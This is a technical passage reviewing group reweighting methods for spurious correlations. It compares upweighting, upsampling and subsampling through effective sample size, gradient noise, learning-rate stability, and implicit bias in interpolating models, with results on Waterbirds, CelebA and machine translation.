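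Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, derive a similar formula for a wider class of models, those with a smooth, convex loss and a strongly convex regulariser (a penalty that keeps the parameters from varying too freely). Their upper bound on the target risk has a bias term, which grows with the squared distance between the chosen group share $\lambda$ and the target share, and a variance term proportional to $1/n_{\text{eff}} = \lambda^2/n_1+(1-\lambda)^2/n_0$, where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the group sizes. The $\lambda$ that minimises the bound lies between the training share and the target share, and it approaches the target share as both groups grow. If a single model is best for both groups, the bias term vanishes and ERM is the best choice.

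The constants in the bound are usually unknown, so Asiaee and Aryan suggest trying eleven evenly spaced mixtures of the two shares and keeping the one with the lowest target-weighted loss on held-out data. They report that this matches or outperforms the alternatives on synthetic data and on Adult and COMPAS, two standard fairness datasets. However, they aim for the best average over a known target population, not the best result for the worst group.

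### Tempered and capped weights

Raising each weight to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is a simple way to correct partially. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ERM, and $\alpha=1$ gives full correction. *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (2026), an astronomy paper, uses such *tempered* weights to evaluate models rather than train them. It chooses $\alpha$ so that the effective sample size is 30% of the test set, which gives $\alpha\approx0.36$ on its data.

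For Waterbirds, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ raises the effective sample size from 652 to about 3,180. But waterbirds on land then make up 6.6% of the objective instead of 25%, and predicting the type of bird from the background alone is 81% accurate on the reweighted data, compared with 50% after full balancing. Partial weights introduce a small error in an estimate in the example with two means, but here they restore part of the benefit of relying on the background, which effective sample size doesn't measure.

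Cortes and colleagues tested two other kinds of partial weight on their toy problem. In the first, they sorted the examples by weight, divided them into equal bins and gave each example the average weight of its bin. One bin gives ERM, and one example per bin gives full correction. With the number of bins chosen by cross-validation, the error fell faster than with full weights. They also tried capping the largest weights, a common remedy. Capping made no difference until it reached the top 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. They expect capping to help less when large weights reflect a real difference between the distributions than when they come from estimation error. The large weights in Waterbirds reflect a real difference, since the top 1.2% belong to the 56 waterbirds on land.

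### Learning the weights from held-out data

Holstege and colleagues avoid the unknown constants by learning one weight per group. Their procedure starts from the standard weights and repeats these steps:

1. Fit the model to the training data with the current weights.
2. Measure its loss on a validation set, using the full inverse-frequency weights there so that the estimate stays unbiased.
3. Compute how a small change in each group's training weight would alter the fitted parameters, and through them the validation loss.
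4. Adjust the weights in the direction that lowers this loss, and rescale them to sum to 1.

After 100 or 200 rounds, they keep the weights with the lowest validation loss. There is only one weight per group, which limits the risk of overfitting the validation set.

They applied this to five existing methods: upweighting, subsampling, group DRO, deep feature reweighting (DFR) and Just Train Twice (JTT). For subsampling, the procedure learned what fraction of each larger group to keep, instead of cutting every group to the size of the smallest. DFR averages ten linear classifiers fitted to balanced subsets of the validation data, and JTT upweights the examples that a first network misclassifies. For group DRO and JTT, the weights minimised the worst-group loss instead of the balanced average.

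Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network separately on Waterbirds, CelebA and a two-label version of MultiNLI with 50,000 training pairs, then refitted only the last layer. They gave every validation set, including the one for Waterbirds, the same skew as the training set. They tuned the regularisation for the standard weights and reused it for the learned ones, which should favour the standard weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, with standard weights first and learned weights second.

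| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upweighting | 82.6 → 85.4 | 85.7 → 87.0 | 72.1 → 76.1 |
| Subsampling | 81.9 → 85.5 | 87.6 → 83.3 | 73.1 → 74.2 |
| DFR | 82.3 → 84.0 | 81.0 → 81.2 | 78.2 → 79.7 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 → 88.5 | 85.3 → 89.7 | 75.7 → 76.4 |
| JTT | 79.3 → 84.9 | 79.2 → 75.6 | 72.4 → 76.2 |

Learned weights raised worst-group accuracy in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The gain on the measure each method optimised was significant at the 10% level in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and at the 5% level in 8. Chance would produce far fewer significant results, even without a correction for multiple tests. But the gains in balanced average accuracy were small. For upweighting, they were 1.1 points on Waterbirds, 0.2 on CelebA and 0.3 on MultiNLI.

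Some of the differences depend on very few images. If blond men are the worst group in CelebA, upweighting's gain of 1.3 points is two or three of the 180 test photographs of blond men. The significance tests compare training runs, so they do not account for uncertainty from the choice of test images. The two losses on CelebA, 4.3 points for subsampling and 3.7 for JTT, are as large as most of the gains. JTT did worse even though its weights were optimised for the worst group, and Holstege and colleagues found no improvement on the validation set either, which suggests that the search for weights failed.

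To test the link with sample size directly, Holstege and colleagues repeated the upweighting comparison on CelebA with smaller fractions of the data. The benefit of learned weights increased as the data shrank, which fits the theory, and peaked at about 10% of the original size. It was smaller at 5%, which they attribute to overfitting a very small validation set. The same problem could affect Waterbirds, where a validation set of 1,199 images with the training proportions contains only about 14 waterbirds on land. The regression formula predicts that the learned weights move towards the training proportions, but higher accuracy does not prove that they did.

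Later methods assign a weight to each example instead of each group. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each training example affects the worst-group loss on a smaller set with group labels, and adjusts the example's weight accordingly. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) derives weights by comparing distributions within each class. On Waterbirds, the middle half of its weights for images of waterbirds on land ranges from 0.91 to 16.07, whereas inverse-frequency weighting gives every such image a weight of 21.4.

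Varying the weights within the smallest group also lowers its effective sample size. If half of the 56 waterbirds on land had a weight of 0.91 and half had 16.07, the effective sample size would be only 31. The variation is worthwhile only if the heavily weighted images are more informative or more reliably labelled than the others.

### When the best weight is larger than inverse frequency

Finite samples do not always favour smaller minority weights. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a linear classifier with two classes and looked for the weight that minimises the higher of the two error rates. Their data are two round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, the loss is squared error, and both $d$ and $n$ grow while their ratio $\delta=d/n$ stays fixed below 1. If the minority class has share $\pi_+$ and the majority $\pi_-$, the weight that equalises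 the error rates is

$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

times the majority's weight. This is also the best weight for the worse class, provided that raising a class's weight always lowers its own error and raises the other's. With a minority share of 20% and one dimension for every five examples, the inverse-frequency ratio is 4, but the best ratio is 7. The two agree only when examples greatly outnumber dimensions. If $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi_+$, no finite weight makes the error rates equal.

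The conflict with Holstege and colleagues arises because the two analyses study different problems. In their regression, a larger minority weight reduces bias but makes the coefficients noisier. In the two-class problem, the weight also has to put the decision boundary in the right place. Giving an example a large weight shifts the fitted boundary towards classifying it correctly, which reduces the example's remaining error and therefore its influence on the fit. The minority therefore needs more than its inverse-frequency weight to move the boundary far enough.

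Even with the best weight, the worst-class error in this model depends on the distance between the clouds and on $d/n_{\text{eff}}$, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size for inverse-frequency weights. For subsampling, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is replaced by the number of examples kept, which is smaller. In the example above, with cloud centres 4 standard deviations apart, the formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5% for the best weight and 9.1% for subsampling.

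Stromberg and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in photographs. They retrained the last layer of a network to recognise straight hair in CelebA, where 21% of the images show it. The best minority weight rose as they reduced the number of retraining examples.

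## Gradient noise under upweighting and upsampling

Upweighting and upsampling have the same expected gradient and the same effective sample size, but they often produce different networks. This is partly because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) bases each step on a small random batch, and upweighted gradients usually vary more from batch to batch than upsampled ones.

### The variance of one draw

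Take a batch of one example. Let $p_g=n_g/n$ be the frequency of group $g$ in the training set, and $s_g$ the mean squared length of the gradients of its examples. Upweighting draws from group $g$ with probability $p_g$ and multiplies the gradient by $w_g=1/(G\,p_g)$, so the expected squared length of its estimate is

$$\sum_g p_g\left(\frac{1}{G\,p_g}\right)^2 s_g=\sum_g\frac{s_g}{G^2p_g}.$$

Upsampling draws from every group with probability $1/G$ and leaves the gradient alone, which gives

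$$\sum_g\frac{s_g}{G}.$$

The variance is the expected squared length minus the squared length of the mean. Both schemes have the same mean, so any difference in variance comes from these two sums. An and colleagues give equivalent formulas for two groups and arbitrary target proportions.

If $s_g$ is the same in every group, the upweighting sum is $n/n_{\text{eff}}$ times the upsampling sum, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. The ratio is 7.35 for Waterbirds, 8.1 for CelebA, 7.4 for MultiNLI and 2.6 for CivilComments. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land account for 73% of the upweighting sum. Close to a minimum of the balanced loss, the mean gradient is nearly zero, so the variances have about the same ratio as the sums. On Waterbirds, upweighting would then need batches of 235 images to be as precise as upsampling with batches of 32. Further from a minimum, the ratio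 of the variances is larger, because subtracting the same quantity from both sums reduces the smaller one by a larger fraction.

*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for class balancing in an appendix and gives it as a reason oversampling is more stable in practice.

Gradients do not have the same length in every group, however. Upweighting is the noisier scheme only if

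$$\sum_g s_g\left(\frac{1}{p_g}-G\right)>0.$$

Rare groups contribute positive terms and common groups negative ones. With two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the data, the bracket is $-8/9$ for the majority and $8$ for the minority, so upweighting is less noisy than upsampling when the majority's mean squared gradient is more than nine times the minority's. For any two groups, the threshold is the ratio of the larger group's size to the smaller's.

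Early in training, the minority is more likely to have the longer gradients, because a network that relies on the background misclassifies it. With a 90% and 10% split, this raises the ratio of the two sums from 2.8, its value for equal gradients, towards a limit of 5. The exception could arise later, if the network has memorised its few minority examples but still makes mistakes on the majority.

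Upsampling gives the least noisy gradients only if all groups have gradients of the same length. If group $g$ is sampled with probability $q_g$ and weighted by $1/(G\,q_g)$ to correct for this, the variance is lowest when $q_g$ is proportional to $\sqrt{s_g}$, the root-mean-square gradient length in the group. Copies of an example also share its accidental details. A theorem in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) shows that this adds a term to the variance of batch gradients, and that synthetic images avoid this term if their own errors are small enough. The theorem does not compare upsampling with upweighting.

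### The learning rate at which a minimum becomes unstable

An and colleagues use an example with one parameter, $\theta$, and two groups to show how extra noise can change which solution SGD finds. The loss of group 1 is a parabola with its lowest point at $\theta=-1$ and is flat for positive $\theta$. The loss of group 2 is the mirror image, with its lowest point at $\theta=1$. The target distribution gives group 1 a share of 0.4 and group 2 a share of 0.6, so $\theta=1$ is the better minimum, with a loss of $-0.3$ against $-0.2$. But 90% of the data come from group 1 and 10% from group 2, so upweighting multiplies the loss of group 1 by 0.44 and the loss of group 2 by 6.

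An and colleagues call a minimum stable if the expected squared distance from it does not grow. Suppose $\theta$ is close to the minimum of a group with target share $a$ and data share $f$. Only draws from that group move $\theta$, because the other group's loss is flat there. Under upsampling, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance by $1-\eta$ with probability $a$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The minimum is therefore stable if

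$$(1-a)+a(1-\eta)^2\le 1,\quad\text{that is, } \eta\le 2.$$

Under upweighting, the step multiplies the distance by $1-\eta a/f$ with probability $f$, and the condition becomes

$$(1-f)+f\left(1-\frac{\eta a}{f}\right)^2\le 1,\quad\text{that is, } \eta\le\frac{2f}{a}.$$

These are rearrangements of their two stability lemmas. The limit for upweighting is 2 divided by the group's weight:

| Highest stable learning rate | Better minimum ($\theta=1$) | Worse minimum ($\theta=-1$) |
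|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2 | 2 |
| Upweighting | 1/3 | 4.5 |

At any learning rate between 1/3 and 4.5, upweighting is unstable at the better minimum, $\theta = 1$, and stable at the worse one, $\theta = -1$. An and colleagues simulated an upweighted run that started at 1.1 with a learning rate of 0.5. Each draw from group 2 multiplies the distance from 1 by $-2$, so $\theta$ moves to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and $-2.2$. After that, only group 1 affects $\theta$, moving it to $-1$, where it stays. Their upsampled run at the same learning rate stayed near 1, though it started further away, at 2.

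### The diffusion argument for small steps

A learning rate below 1/3 makes both minima stable, but An and colleagues argue that upweighting remains unreliable. With small steps, SGD behaves approximately like a particle that drifts downhill while random kicks push it about:

$$d\Theta=-\nabla V(\Theta)\,dt+\sqrt{\eta}\,\Sigma(\Theta)^{1/2}\,dB.$$

Here $V$ is the balanced loss, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradient estimates and $B$ is Brownian motion. Strong gradient noise makes the parameters more likely to leave the region around a minimum of $V$.

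Replacing the parabolas with V-shaped valleys, in which the noise is nearly constant, and giving the flat parts a slight slope produces a solvable equation. Under upsampling, the variance of the gradient is about 0.24 in both valleys. Under upweighting, it is 3.24 in the better valley and 0.018 in the worse one, a ratio of 182. In the long run, upsampling favours the better minimum, while upweighting favours the worse one if the data proportions are far enough from the target. In a simulation with a learning rate of 0.12, an upweighted run that started at 0.9 crossed to the worse minimum, while an upsampled run stayed at the better one.

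The time needed to leave a valley grows exponentially as the learning rate falls, so training may end long before these long-run frequencies apply. In the paper's simulations, upsampling was no longer more reliable than upweighting at learning rates below 0.12. The argument is therefore no reason to expect upweighting to fail in a run of ordinary length with a small enough learning rate.

The analysis extends to several convex valleys in one dimension, and to more dimensions if the noise is constant within each region. An and colleagues describe the general case in many dimensions as an open problem.

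The toy losses also differ from a spurious correlation. In the toy problem, each minimum suits one group and the other group's loss is flat there, so only the rare, heavily weighted examples hold $\theta$ at the better minimum. In Waterbirds, a network that recognises the bird itself does well on all four groups, and the common images also help keep it at that solution. The toy problem's specific limits do not carry over to real networks, but a weight still multiplies the learning rate for the examples that have it. A learning rate that suits unweighted training may therefore be too high for an example with a weight of 21.4.

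### Experiments with small networks

An and colleagues also compared the schemes on two real datasets, using three-layer networks and averaging over ten runs. The first, Bank Marketing, records whether bank clients took out a term deposit; 4,640 did and 36,548 did not. For this task they measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the network scores a random client who took out a deposit above a random client who did not. The second task was to predict median house values in California, using data from 11,767 cheap districts and 1,726 expensive ones.

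| | No balancing | Upweighting | Upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, area under the curve (higher is better) | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.952 |
| California housing, reported error (lower is better) | 103,900 | 90,400 to 93,600 | 79,700 |

The range for upweighting in the housing task covers assumed group-size ratios of 7, 9 and 12. The true ratio is 6.8. Upsampling had an error 12% to 15% lower than upweighting at all three ratios, and varied less between runs.

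These results fit the theory but do not isolate the effect of gradient noise. Both experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, whereas the theory covers plain SGD. The comparison may also have given upsampling more training. If An and colleagues repeated the bank's subscribers until they matched the non-subscribers in number, upsampling made 77% more updates over the five passes through the data than upweighting did. Neither experiment measured worst-group accuracy.

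The paper's third experiment, from reinforcement learning, is closer to the theory because it used a fixed learning rate without Adam. The task was to estimate the long-run rewards of moving left or right at random around a ring of 32 states, using data from a policy that preferred one direction. As that preference grew, the upweighted estimates became worse, while the resampled ones stayed close to the exact values.

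Upweighting can also fail to help for reasons other than gradient noise. *Comparing Importance Sampling Based Methods for Mitigating the Effect of Class Imbalance* (2024) reports that multiplying the loss on rare labels in the Planet image dataset by factors from 1.5 to 10 had no consistent effect on accuracy. Images in that dataset can have several labels, so upweighting a rare label also upweighted the common labels on the same image.

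### Batches in practice

About 69% of uniformly sampled batches of 32 Waterbirds images contain no waterbird on land. When a batch contains exactly one, upweighting gives that image nearly half of the batch's total weight. Upsampling puts eight such images in an average batch, and only about one batch in 10,000 has none. Both methods give the network the same average correction, but upweighting delivers it in occasional large updates rather than steadily.

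Some implementations soften these jolts by dividing the weighted loss by the total weight in the batch instead of the number of examples. PyTorch, a widely used software library, does this by default in its class-weighted cross-entropy loss. The division biases the correction, because batches with a heavy example also have a large divisor. At batch size one, the weight cancels completely:

$$\frac{w_g\,\nabla\ell}{w_g}=\nabla\ell,$$

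so training reduces to ERM. With batches of 32, waterbirds on land receive about 16% of the weight on average, instead of the intended 25%. The bias shrinks as batches grow. Dividing by the number of examples avoids it.

Larger batches reduce the gradient variance of both schemes in proportion to batch size, so the ratio of the variances stays the same but the noise matters less. In An and colleagues' example with parabolas, averaging 32 draws per step instead of using one raises the learning-rate limit at the better minimum from 1/3 to 2.6 for upweighting and from 2 to 3.3 for upsampling. The gap closes more slowly for rarer groups. For a group as rare as waterbirds on land, with a target share of 25%, the same calculation puts upsampling's limit at 21 times upweighting's with single draws and still 3.3 times with batches of 32.

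Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a chosen length, also prevents large updates. But under upweighting, the longest gradients tend to come from the minority, so clipping undoes part of the correction. Suppose all Waterbirds images have gradients of length 1 before weighting, each batch has one image, and the threshold is 1. Under upweighting, clipping then reduces waterbirds on land from 25% of the total gradient length to 2.2%. Clipping has no effect under upsampling, because every gradient still has length 1.

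Adam divides each parameter's step by a running root-mean-square of its recent gradients. Multiplying all weights by the same constant therefore makes almost no difference, unlike in plain SGD. Adam also limits the damage from a single heavily weighted example. Upweighting and upsampling have the same expected gradient, but upweighting's noisier gradients increase the divisor. On Waterbirds, if all examples have gradients of equal length and the mean gradient is close to zero, the divisor is about $\sqrt{7.35}\approx2.7$ times as large as under upsampling, so the expected update is smaller.

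An adaptive optimiser does not replace balancing either. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) tested AdamW, a variant of Adam, without any balancing on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. At the most severe imbalance, the minority needed 220% to 465% extra training to catch up, depending on the network. The delay was about as long as under SGD.

### Tests on translation and language models

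The most direct test of gradient noise comes from machine translation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, trained networks to translate English into Romanian, with 600,000 sentence pairs, together with either French (40 million) or Czech (56 million). They used a partial form of upsampling in which language $i$, with $n_i$ pairs, has probability

$$q_i=\frac{n_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

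The temperature $\tau$ controls the strength of the correction. A value of 1 keeps the original proportions, and very large values make all languages equally likely. At $\tau=5$, Romanian's share rises from 1.5% to 30% when paired with French. The equivalent weight is about 20, close to the weight for waterbirds on land.

For each temperature, they also trained an upweighted network with the same expected objective. In the pairing with Czech, the variance of the gradient's length across batches was 0.62 with upsampling and 2.25 with upweighting. Upsampling reduced the validation loss faster at temperatures of 2, 3 and 5, and its lead grew with the temperature. These runs used Adam and accumulated gradients over eight batches of up to 32,768 tokens (words or word pieces), so neither Adam nor large batches removed the difference.

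Li and colleagues also present a theorem that upweighting never has lower variance than upsampling. In the proof, they assume that the squared gradient is equal across languages, so the theorem does not cover the exception above, in which the majority has much longer gradients.

They report that both schemes eventually reached the same validation loss, as expected from their shared objective. However, upsampling overfitted Romanian at temperatures of 3 and 5 when it was paired with French. It is therefore safe to expect equal final losses only when overfitting does not begin first.

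Their remedy, Cooldown, uses $\tau=5$ for the first half of training and $\tau=1$ for the second. In a translation test with more languages, its average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 32.4 for languages with little data and 28.1 for those with the most. A constant temperature of 5 gave 32.4 and 26.6, and the original proportions gave 30.4 and 28.3. Cooldown thus matched the constant temperature on languages with little data and scored only 0.2 points below the original proportions on those with the most. This test compared only sampling schedules and did not include an upweighted version of Cooldown.

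A later experiment by a different team favours loss weights, but it addresses a different question. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general knowledge for every token of mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 31.4% to 32.3%.

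The two models were trained on the same data but had different expected objectives, so the gain does not show that upweighting is better than upsampling. A matched comparison would be between a 7:1 mixture with mathematics weighted sevenfold and an unweighted 1:1 mixture. *Beyond Data Schedule* plots both, but mainly claims that some weights improve on an unweighted model trained on the same mixture. The unweighted 1:1 mixture remained at the end of the trade-off between the two tests that favors mathematics.

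The experiment suggests that upsampling is not always better. The paper's theory covers two kinds of data that affect separate parameters and never run out. The weights then act as separate learning rates, and tuning them can produce a pair of losses that no mixture with a single learning rate can match or beat on both kinds of data. This effect helps here because the mathematics data benefit from larger steps, but it does harm in An and colleagues' example, where the minority's effective learning rate becomes too high. However, the comparison of mixtures rests mostly on single runs and concerns average capabilities rather than spurious correlations.

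## Why weights lose their effect in models that fit every training example

A straight line fitted to a curve has to miss somewhere, and the weights determine where. A model that can pass through every point doesn't face this trade-off. If a network fits the training examples perfectly, which researchers call *interpolation*, the loss of every example is zero, so the weighted sum of those losses is zero for any weights. The network then minimises the ERM objective, the balanced objective and every other positively weighted objective at once.

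Many networks can fit every example in the same training set. One might recognise the birds in Waterbirds, while another relies on the background and memorises the 240 exceptions. The weighted loss is essentially the same for both, so which one is learned depends on the training algorithm. An algorithm's tendency to reach one solution rather than another is called its *implicit bias*.

### A short proof for squared loss

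The argument is simplest for linear regression with more parameters than examples, a case treated by Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. The model predicts $\theta\cdot x$ and pays half the squared error. With weights $q_i$ and learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=-\eta\sum_i q_i\,(\theta_t\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i.$$

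Every step is a linear combination of the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, so training can reach only parameters that differ from the starting point by such a combination. If no input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one reachable $\theta$ fits all $n$ examples. The weights affect the path and speed of training, but every run whose training loss falls to zero ends at that $\theta$.

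Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, upweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

### Logistic loss and the maximum margin

Classifiers usually train with the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m=y\,f(x)$ is the example's *margin*, the model's raw score counted as positive if it favours the correct label ($y$ is $+1$ or $-1$). This loss gets close to zero but never reaches it. If a linear classifier separates the two classes, multiplying all its parameters by a constant above 1 lowers the loss, so the parameters grow without limit during training. The predicted labels depend only on the parameters' direction.

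Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction tends to the *maximum-margin separator*, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. For a large margin $m$, an example's loss and its influence on the gradient are both proportional to $e^{-m}$.
2. As the parameters grow, all margins grow by the same factor, and the gaps between them widen. An example with margin 1 has 1.6 times the influence of one with margin 1.5. After the parameters have grown twentyfold, the margins are 20 and 30, and the ratio is 22,000.
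3. Eventually only the examples nearest to the boundary, the *support vectors*, affect the direction. A direction built from these examples alone satisfies the mathematical conditions for the maximum margin.

A weight $w$ changes the influence of an example to $w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$, as if its margin were smaller by $\ln w$. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land has 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, which is equivalent to reducing its margin by 4.1. That reduction matters a lot when margins are around 5, but very little when they are around 500.

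Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that giving an example a whole-number weight, such as 3, is the same as including that many copies of it. The copies lie in the same place, so they do not change which boundary is farthest from the nearest example. The same argument applies to upsampling, which also repeats examples. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account for general weights. According to Wang and colleagues, it covers linear classifiers and, under further assumptions about separability, nonlinear networks.

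### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the common class has points at 1, 0 and further left, and the rare class has points at 3 and further right. The maximum-margin threshold is 2, halfway between the nearest opposing points. Now let the classifier's score be $s(x-\theta)$, with slope $s$ and threshold $\theta$, and give the rare class a weight of $W$. Counting only the points at 1 and 3, and using the exponential form of the loss, the total is

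$$e^{-s(\theta-1)}+W\,e^{-s(3-\theta)},$$

which is lowest at

$$\theta=2-\frac{\ln W}{2s}.$$

| Slope $s$ | Threshold, $W=1$ | Threshold, $W=10$ | Threshold, $W=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.94 | 1.88 |
| 80 | 2 | 1.99 | 1.97 |

Weighting the rare class moves the threshold towards the common class, but the shift disappears as the slope grows. Deleting the point at 1 has a lasting effect because the nearest opposing points are then 0 and 3, so the threshold converges to 1.5. Subsampling can therefore change a solution that weighting cannot, but only if it discards a point that determines the boundary. This is likely when it discards most of a group, as it does with landbirds on land in Waterbirds.

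Giving a point a tiny weight has a different long-run effect from deleting it. If the point at 1 has a weight of one millionth, it influences the threshold less than the point at 0 does until the slope exceeds $\ln(10^6)\approx13.8$. The point at 1 then dominates, and the threshold returns to 2.

However, example weights can take a very long time to lose their effect. In the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the parameters grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling their size means squaring the number of steps. The loss falls roughly as $1/t$ after $t$ steps, while the distance from the maximum-margin direction usually shrinks only as $1/\log t$. The theorem is also specific to gradient descent, and adaptive optimisers such as Adam have a different implicit bias. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the weights lose their effect in a real network within a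 realistic training time.

### The first evidence from deep networks

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10. They weighted one class above the other by factors of up to 256 and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the networks labelled as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relation to that share.

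Networks trained with different weights also tended to give individual images the same label. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine training runs for each of 17 weightings. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 votes agreed. Among runs that shared a weighting and differed only in their random starting point, 78% agreed. The comparison is slightly uneven because majority votes average out some of the randomness between runs, but it gives no sign that a 256-fold weight mattered more than the random starting point.

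The weights still made no meaningful difference when the researchers flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. The networks could fit all the labels, including the flipped ones. Flipping labels tested the possible objection that cats and dogs are easy to separate in principle, so the best classifier is the same for any weights.

When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class. Reducing the larger class's weight by the same factor did not restore the balance. Byrd and Lipton concluded that subsampling might be an alternative to weighting when the training set is large enough.

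L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, preserved part of the weights' effect. So did batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics from each batch. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help. The results for L2 and dropout fit the theory, since an L2 penalty keeps the parameters from growing without limit and dropout does not. Why batch normalisation helped is less clear, because those networks still had large parameters in their final layer. The effect of weighting also faded under Adam, an optimiser the theorem does not cover.

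The weights in these experiments applied to classes, and the images had no known spurious attribute. The results therefore show that weights can lose their effect, but not how that loss affects a minority group.

### Larger models and worse groups

Sagawa and colleagues studied that question in 2020 by varying the size of models trained with upweighting. For CelebA, they trained ten-layer image networks with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network, applied between 1 and 10,000 random projections to the resulting features, and fitted a logistic regression to the projections with almost no regularisation. Using more projections makes it easier for the model to fit every training image.

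| Worst-group test error | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Upweighting, best small model | 25.6% (width 1) | 26.6% (90 projections) |
| Upweighting, models that fit all training data | over 60% in the largest models | 42.4% at best |
| ERM, all sizes | over 50% | about 44% |

As the models grew, average test error fell but worst-group test error rose. The best small models did not fit the training data perfectly, with worst-group training errors of 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds. Large upweighted models had zero training error in every group but did poorly on new images of blond men and waterbirds on land. On Waterbirds, upweighting barely improved on ERM in the interpolating models, as the maximum-margin argument predicts. The argument fits the CelebA networks less closely because they used batch normalisation and a weak L2 penalty.

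Failure on small groups could have other causes, such as noisier labels, so Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with artificial data. Each of the 3,000 training examples had 100 *core* features with information about the label and 100 *spurious* features with information about the attribute, which matched the label in 90% of the examples. The noise variance was 100 for the core features and 1 for the spurious ones. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the worst-group error of very large models levelled off at around 55%.

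Replacing the spurious features with pure noise removed the harm from model size, as did making the attribute match the label in only half of the examples. In both cases, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. Making the spurious features noisier also reduced the harm, and large models did worse than small ones only when the spurious features were at least as informative as the core ones.

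### Memorising the fewest examples

Sagawa and colleagues propose that large models are biased towards solutions that require memorising few examples. A rough count for the artificial data illustrates this. Averaging 100 core features leaves noise with variance 1, so a rule based on their average mislabels about 16% of examples. A model that uses this rule has to memorise about 480 of the 3,000 training examples to fit them all. The spurious features identify the attribute almost perfectly, so a model that uses them has to memorise only the 300 examples in which attribute and label disagree. If the two disagreed in half of the examples, that model would have to memorise 1,500, and using the core features would require less memorisation.

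The paper formalises this idea in a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features. When $N is large enough, the training examples' noise patterns are nearly at right angles to one another. The model can then memorise an example by adding a multiple of its noise pattern to the parameter vector, which corrects the prediction for that example and hardly affects the others. Each memorised example adds a similar amount to the squared length of the parameter vector.

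Finding the maximum-margin separator is equivalent to finding the shortest parameter vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The squared length of a suitable vector that uses only the spurious feature and noise is at most

$$\text{constant}+\text{constant}\times n_{\min},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples. Any suitable vector that uses only the core feature and noise has a squared length of at least a constant times the total number of examples, $n$. If the minority is small enough, relying on the spurious feature gives the shorter vector.

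The full theorem also covers models that mix both features. If the core feature is noisy and the spurious one is precise, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing, under both ERM and upweighting. Without the noise features, the model cannot memorise, and upweighting brings the worst-group error below one quarter when data are plentiful. But the proof requires at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, whereas Waterbirds has 19. It shows that the mechanism can cause failure, but does not establish how large the effect is on the benchmarks.

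Sagawa and colleagues also note that their model assumes the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature. In real images, the two might be equally reliable, but the core feature, such as a bird's shape, could be harder to represent than a spurious one, such as a blue background. A large network could then prefer the spurious feature because it is easier to represent.

### Subsampling in large models

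If reliance on the spurious feature depends on how few examples break the pattern, removing majority examples should make models rely more on the core feature. The paper tested this by training models of every size on balanced subsets. Larger models trained this way had lower average and worst-group error than smaller ones, on both image datasets and the artificial data.

On CelebA, a large network trained on a subsample of 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best upweighted network, which was also the smallest, trained on all the images and had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. The subsampled networks trained for 500 epochs and the upweighted ones for 50, but the subsampled networks processed about a third as many images in total because their training sets were so much smaller.

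Subsampling can therefore make up for its lower statistical precision by changing which classifier the algorithm finds, but the result depends on the data, as the later analysis of loss tails shows.

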